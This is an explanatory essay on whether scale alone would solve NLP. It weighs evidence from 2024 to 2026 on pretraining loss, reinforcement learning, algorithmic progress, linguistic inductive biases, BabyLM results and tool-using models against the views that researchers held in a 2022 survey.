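In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years a leading advocate of scale, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. He predicted at the NeurIPS conference that December that pretraining "as we know it" would end, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, observed that for a year the leading companies had released surprisingly strong smaller models, but no larger ones that were dramatically better than their predecessors.

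OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in a post that there was no wall. Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining, which meant doing more or less the same thing at larger scales. GPT-4.5 increased pretraining by another factor of ten, and OpenAI quietly retired it. By then, developers had turned to reinforcement learning. Its weakness is that a model may write thousands of tokens and receive only a single right-or-wrong signal, whereas pretraining gives it something to learn from at every token.

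GPT-5 followed in August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) judged that AI had progressed somewhat faster that year than historically, but without a very large jump, despite much more reinforcement learning and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. In November, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers.

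Outsiders had few hard numbers until November 2026, when Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token. (They are not comparable with Chinchilla's loss, which DeepMind measured on different text.)

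*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference in the data between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from post-training, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Loss then began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted one straight line to the models before February 2026 and another to those after it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year along the first line and 0.156 a year along the second, about seven times as fast.

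The pessimists of 2024 therefore seem to have been right about the next year or so of pretraining, but wrong if they thought it could bring little further improvement. The evidence is not conclusive. Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its sample is small. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons between models from before and after the change. A model can also get better at predicting a software company's code without getting better at predicting a novel or a page of Northern Sámi.

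### Progress while pretraining stalled

Overall progress was fast in 2024 and 2025 even though gains from pretraining were weak. Epoch AI's index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It does this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with growth speeding up in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. A year later, "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

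METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to complete each one. A model's time horizon is how long these people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Greenblatt estimates that the doubling time had historically been about seven months, and was about four and a half months in 2025.

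Anyone who inferred from the disappointment over GPT-4.5 that AI progress had stalled was therefore mistaken. It is harder to say how much progress has sped up. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. A rise from 127 to 137 on an index might be a bigger or smaller improvement than a rise from 137 to 147, and a 20-hour task need not be twice as hard as a 10-hour one. This weakens any claim that progress is exactly "twice as fast", but it does less to weaken the claim that progress has continued, because today's models do things that no earlier model could do.

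A more serious limitation for language research is that these measures favour work that a program can check. Epoch AI warns that tasks that are harder to verify may not have seen the same acceleration. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's latest tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of NLP is closer to this kind of work than to programming. No program can reliably tell whether a summary picked out the right points or a translation has the right tone, so the method behind the recent acceleration helps least with some of the problems that the 2022 statements were about.

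### More compute or better algorithms

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to algorithmic progress, meaning improved methods that get more capability from the same compute. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, which is at most 170 times Chinchilla's total. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also credited better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Kaplan and McCandlish are listed first on the 2020 paper on scaling laws, so neither has a history of underrating compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

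An outside estimate supports this. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) combined models' abilities on a common scale with estimates of their training compute, and found that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match last year's model with a sixth of the compute. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. If the same is true of other recent models, analysts have credited compute with some gains that came from better methods, and the true rate is higher than sixfold.

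However, algorithmic progress includes not only new methods but also cleaner data, better settings and what Raschka calls "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix. A scale maximalist could fairly say that "scaled-up implementations" of existing techniques were always going to need a lot of tuning. Kaplan's evidence strongly suggests that compute alone doesn't explain the progress, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the field needed methods unknown in 2022.

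Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate, because some algorithms help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another, using better algorithms, with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company ran the new algorithms on only 10^25 operations, the old ones would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, a gain of 2.5 times. The rest of the apparent gain depended on the extra compute.

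Davidson expects the distortion to be small when companies measure progress every few months, but it can be huge over a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they added up the gains from individual innovations in small-scale tests, they could account for less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with compute. For the 2022 debate, this means that scale and new methods complemented each other more than they competed. The transformer would have brought little gain on the computers of 2012, and the networks it replaced would have benefited much less than transformers did from vastly more compute.

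Reports on whether progress has sped up differ between companies. Google DeepMind published Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. According to the news site Decrypt, the lab credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, and saw no significant acceleration in its own progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI systems helping with the research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

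nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, suggested a simpler explanation in November 2026. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have got its boost from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, a single general method, applied at scale, accounts for both accelerations. That would be the best evidence yet for the people who expected new methods, provided that they may count this one as new.

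### What researchers have thought since

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds of them gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. In the survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. That percentage may be based on fewer than 475 people, since respondents could skip topics and only slightly more than 55% answered the questions about reasoning.

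This 76% and the 83% who rejected the scaling statement come from different questions, so comparing them is a poor way to measure how much opinion had moved. Producing AGI is much harder than solving the practical problems of one field, and somebody could think that scaling will perfect translation without producing a general intelligence. "Current approaches" had also changed by early 2025 to include o1, which a strict reader would count as a new technique under the 2022 wording. And the 2022 statement granted all the compute and data that could exist this century, which makes it easier to agree with.

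Not all of the 76% were waiting for new general methods. In the AAAI survey's section on reasoning, 61.8% of respondents estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons as well as a person. A second NLP metasurvey would allow a direct comparison with 2022, but Michael and colleagues do not appear to have run one.

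## The view that linguistic structure or expert-designed bias would be needed

About half of the 2022 respondents thought that at least one important problem would require experts to build knowledge about language, or some other strong bias, into the system, no matter how good general methods became.

### Three representations of one sentence

The statement about linguistic structure mentioned word sense, syntax and semantic graphs. The table shows what each would record about the sentence "The bank approved her loan" and how an older system might have used that information.

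| Representation | What it records | A use in an older system |
|---|---|---|
| Word-sense label | "Bank" means a financial institution here | Translating it into German as *Bank* and not *Ufer*, the edge of a river |
| Syntax tree | "The bank" is the subject of "approved" and "her loan" is the object | Giving the German word for "her" the ending that an object needs |
| Semantic graph | An act of approving, with a link to the bank as approver and a link to the loan as the thing approved | Answering "Who approved the loan?" however the text words it |

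Typically, a separate program produced each representation and passed it to the next program, so an early mistake could cause errors in every later step. Linguists wrote the rules for these programs by hand or marked up thousands of sentences for the programs to learn from.

A transformer has no such stages. It does have inductive biases, such as letting a token draw on a distant token as directly as on its neighbour and applying the same operations at every position, but its designers did not take these from linguistic theory. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University told Quanta Magazine that Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, almost joked at a workshop about how little the design owed to insights about language. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin still thinks it is "not conceptually the right model" for the job, but he hadn't realised how well a conceptually wrong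 model could do with enough data.

A transformer may still learn something like syntax from text, and researchers often find traces of grammar in its internal numbers. That would not make the linguistic-structure statement true, because it is about discrete representations grounded in linguistic theory.

### The case for building structure in

The best argument for this view starts from how little language children need to learn syntax. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews evidence that children reach adult-like syntax by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. Chinchilla trained on about 20,000 times as much, and many later models trained on more.

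Children also seem to pick the right rule when their evidence fits several. English speakers turn "The boy can swim" into "Can the boy swim?" A child could conclude that speakers move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or that they move the main clause's auxiliary. For "The boy who is smiling can swim", the first rule gives the ungrammatical "Is the boy who smiling can swim?", while the second gives the correct "Can the boy who is smiling swim?" Children learn the second rule although they rarely hear sentences that show which one is right. The linguist Noam Chomsky took this as evidence for universal grammar.

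Engineers can conclude, more modestly, that a learner with the right bias needs far less data, which matters most for small languages such as Northern Sámi. This doesn't mean a model trained on trillions of words of English needs the same bias.

Another argument for built-in structure concerns new combinations of familiar words. Somebody who learns the made-up verb "dax" can immediately understand "dax twice", and a system with a grammar can do the same because its rules apply to every verb. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, nearly always failed on such commands if the verb had appeared only on its own in training. In 2023 they got a standard transformer to succeed nearly every time, after training it on a long series of small invented tasks. So the network did not need built-in structure, although experts had carefully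 designed its training.

### Which biases hold up at scale

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten network designs with different biases. They trained more than 100 models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same English web text for the same number of steps. They then trained each model further on standard tests of language understanding. The table gives scores on one of these tests, SuperGLUE, for the smallest and "large" versions of five designs.

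| Design | What is distinctive about it | Smallest | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Any token can draw on any other | 56.9 | 78.3 |
| Evolved Transformer | An automated search found the design | 57.1 | 77.1 |
| Universal Transformer | The network reuses one layer again and again | 56.1 | 73.4 |
| Lightweight convolution | Tokens draw mainly on their neighbours | 51.3 | 65.6 |
| Performer | A cheaper approximation of attention | 48.8 | 52.4 |

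(The sizes match only roughly. The large Universal Transformer has 283 million parameters, the large Evolved Transformer has a billion, and the other three have about 740 million.)

The standard transformer gained the most from scale, though it was not the best design at every size. The Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead of it at the smallest size and slightly behind at the large one. A bias added because it helped in a small experiment may therefore stop helping in a larger model, much as the Bitter Lesson would suggest. But none of the ten designs contained a grammar, so the study can't show that the benefit of a linguistic bias would fade in the same way. The study also counts against the view that only scale matters, since the Performer barely improved with size.

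### Brackets before English

Researchers can also supply a bias through training data, without changing the network. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) briefly trained transformers on strings of brackets before training them on English. In the artificial language that worked best, every opening bracket has a matching closing one, but pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. Nested pairs resemble phrases inside phrases, while crossing pairs resemble certain Swiss German sentences in which a series of nouns comes before a series of verbs, and the first noun goes with the first verb, the second with the second, and so on.

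A model with a billion parameters reached a given loss after training on 1.63 billion tokens of English. A second model, trained first on about 0.03 billion tokens of brackets and then on English, reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total. That is 33% fewer, and each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English. In tests on a smaller model, the brackets also improved judgements of grammar, while the same amount of extra English at that stage did not.

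The researchers tested why training on brackets first helped. Training first on random strings made the model worse. Strings with the same short-range statistics as the brackets, but without the matching rule, helped less than the brackets did. The researchers also removed half of the model's attention heads, which relate tokens to one another. A model that kept the heads it had relied on for brackets did better on English than models that kept a random half.

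This is good evidence that a bias towards hierarchy is useful, but hardly evidence that one is necessary. Hu and colleagues measured the benefit by how much more English the ordinary model needed to catch up, and it did catch up. The brackets also made some kinds of grammatical judgement worse, and too many of them did harm. The experiment used 1.63 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Chinchilla used, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would survive at full scale.

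A later experiment was less encouraging. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained small models first on artificial grammars, piano music, protein sequences or cellular automata (rows of cells that change by simple rules), and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. With the best of this non-language data, models needed only about 60% of the usual tokens to reach the same loss. But none of it reliably improved scores on language tests, and even the most promising kind added less than a percentage point. Training first on English Wikipedia added more than a point and lowered the loss much further.

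The grammars in this experiment came from English sentences that linguists had annotated, but they lowered the loss no more than piano music did. The models don't seem to have picked up anything specifically linguistic in the first stage.

### Learning from a child's share of text

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has tested how much a model can learn from an amount of text closer to what a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the main contests' limits of 100 million and 10 million words and adds a contest for English, Dutch and Chinese.

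One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. In the studies that Bazin and colleagues compared, GPT-BERT scored highest, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%.

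These models do much worse on the constructions that Chomsky's argument is about. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of them and did little better than chance at forming questions. Training on more text, up to 50 million words, didn't help with questions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the experiments have not shown whether syntax can be learned without a language-specific bias.

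The comparison with children is loose. Models may go through their training text ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children, and a third was synthetic text from a much larger language model. In another study, training a model on conversations with children rather than on Wikipedia made no difference to its BLiMP scores, which suggests that these networks don't learn as children do.

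The methods that have worked in BabyLM are better evidence about the 2022 dispute. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the best entries changed the network design or the training objective. GPT-BERT, for instance, learns both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones, and no new entry in the 100-million-word contest beat it on language tasks. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by putting simple sentences first, using measures such as sentence length or the depth of the syntax tree. This didn't help consistently, but using the model's own errors to decide what it trained on did help. So general methods have done better so far, even with little data, where expert knowledge should be most valuable.

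### Helpful is not the same as necessary

A bias that reduces the training text needed by a third is worth having, but for a language like English a developer can use more text instead. A bias that helps when data are scarce is necessary only if more data can't be obtained and nothing else can make up for the shortage. Small languages meet the first condition, but whether they meet the second is an open question, because models transfer a lot of what they learn from larger languages.

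Linguistic structure is also difficult to obtain in practice, because somebody has to produce it and the languages with the least text tend to have the fewest linguists working on them. Universal Dependencies, the best-known collection of syntactic annotation, covers over 150 languages out of roughly 7,000. The figure comes from *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (Opitz, Wein and Schneider, 2025), the fullest recent defence of linguistics within the field.

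"Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics" makes a good case that the field depends on linguistics in the six areas its acronym stands for: resources, evaluation, low-resource settings, interpretability, explanation and the study of language. Researchers ranked machine translation systems correctly by quality only when professional translators, rather than untrained online workers, judged them. Linguistic test sets showed that most automatic measures of translation hardly penalise a reversed negation. Researchers who study what happens inside a model need terms such as "subject" and "clause" to describe what they find.

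The linguistic-structure statement is about what a solution has to contain, so most of this has no bearing on it. A translation system can work without syntax trees even if linguists chose its training data and wrote its tests. Opitz and colleagues more or less accept this. They say linguistics is "no longer front and center" in how people build practical systems, and that for translation and question answering in major languages, the future of explicit representations "remains to be seen".

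Their case comes closest to the statement in low-resource work. Some languages in Canada pack so much into one word that a speech recogniser keeps encountering new words, and a system given information about how such words are formed might cope better. In another example, language models learned to translate a language, up to a point, from a single grammar book, though they did much worse than a linguist who had read the same book. A linguist's analysis in the grammar book was indispensable, but the models received it as ordinary text rather than as a built-in discrete representation, so on a strict reading of the statement it doesn't count.

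A scholar of language who wants to find every relative clause in a million documents needs grammatical labels, because the labels are the result they want. If that counts as an "important real-world application", the linguistic-structure statement is trivially true. Respondents were presumably thinking of applications for users who don't care about grammar, such as translation.

### Does a code interpreter count?

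The inductive-bias statement is harder to judge because its examples include "symbolic systems", which are now part of everyday AI. To add up a column of figures, a chatbot can write a short program and run it in a code interpreter, which follows the rules of the programming language exactly. Other systems use Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by explicit logical rules.

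Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has for decades criticised relying on neural networks alone, argued in 2025 that recent models had vindicated neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks with symbolic systems. He cited examples such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which do better on some tests when they can run code. In his view, the companies improved their products by adding what critics had said was missing.

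An inductive bias shapes what a model learns from its data, so an interpreter that the model calls after training is not one. Supporters of built-in structure also usually wanted experts to decide how a system should break a problem down, whereas today the network determines when to write a program and what to put in it.

Lean is a harder case for this reply. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, from 2024, learned by attempting proofs in Lean, which allowed only valid steps and whose proof checks supplied the reward. Experts had designed Lean's rules, and those rules shaped what the network learned. One can still call this feedback, like any other training on checkable answers. But a system that cannot take an invalid step has a strong constraint built into it, and "expert-designed strong inductive bias" is a reasonable description of that constraint.

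On balance, the reply fits ordinary code interpreters, but Marcus has the stronger argument on AlphaProof. Even then, the inductive-bias statement requires that some important NLP problem can't be solved without the symbolic part. Proving theorems is not an NLP problem, though exact calculation might be part of one, such as reliably summarizing a company's accounts. A model can do long multiplication by writing out the steps, but an interpreter uses less compute and is much less likely to make a mistake, so a developer could reasonably call it necessary in practice. Tools therefore support the statement only if the interpreter counts as a bias and summarizing the accounts counts as an NLP problem. Anyone who accepts both should think the statement is already close to true.

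Tools would matter to the linguistic-structure statement only if models had to call an ordinary grammatical parser to solve some important problem, and there is little sign of this in widely used languages. A Python interpreter doesn't count, because the syntax tree it builds describes the Python program and contains nothing about the senses of "bank" or the objects of English verbs.

### The prediction for 2030

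The remaining statement, Q2-4, is the prediction that linguistics or cognitive science would clearly inspire one of the five most-cited systems in 2030. Michael and colleagues found it particularly surprising that 61% agreed. They wrote that the most-cited systems of 2022 took little from cognitive science beyond rough notions of neurons, attention and tokens, all of which are much older than the statement's 50-year limit.

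That has not changed much. The leading language models are still mostly transformers or close relatives, and the main addition since 2022 has been large-scale reinforcement learning. Even the tokens have little to do with linguistics. Developers usually create them with a procedure originally designed to compress data, which merges the characters that most often occur together, whether or not the result is a meaningful part of a word.

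Michael and colleagues may have been a little strict, though. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences, and found that it had learned to group nouns and verbs without being given labels for either. This finding is specific, falls well within the 50 years, and resembles what language models do now. But Elman's influence on GPT is probably too indirect to count as "clear inspiration", and if it did count, the prediction would already have been true when it was made.

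The crossing pairs in the bracket experiment go back to work from the 1980s, when linguists showed that Swiss German has patterns that simpler kinds of grammar cannot describe. If a developer first trained a top-five system on such strings and explained why, the prediction would plainly have come true. Linguists' tests and annotations would not be enough, because the system itself has to be inspired by linguistics.

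Much also depends on whether "most-cited systems in 2030" refers to citations over a system's whole life or only those made during 2030. The transformer and BERT, Google's 2018 language model, have a lead in total citations that newcomers can hardly make up in four years. A new design still has a chance to be among the most cited during 2030, but it would have to appear soon.
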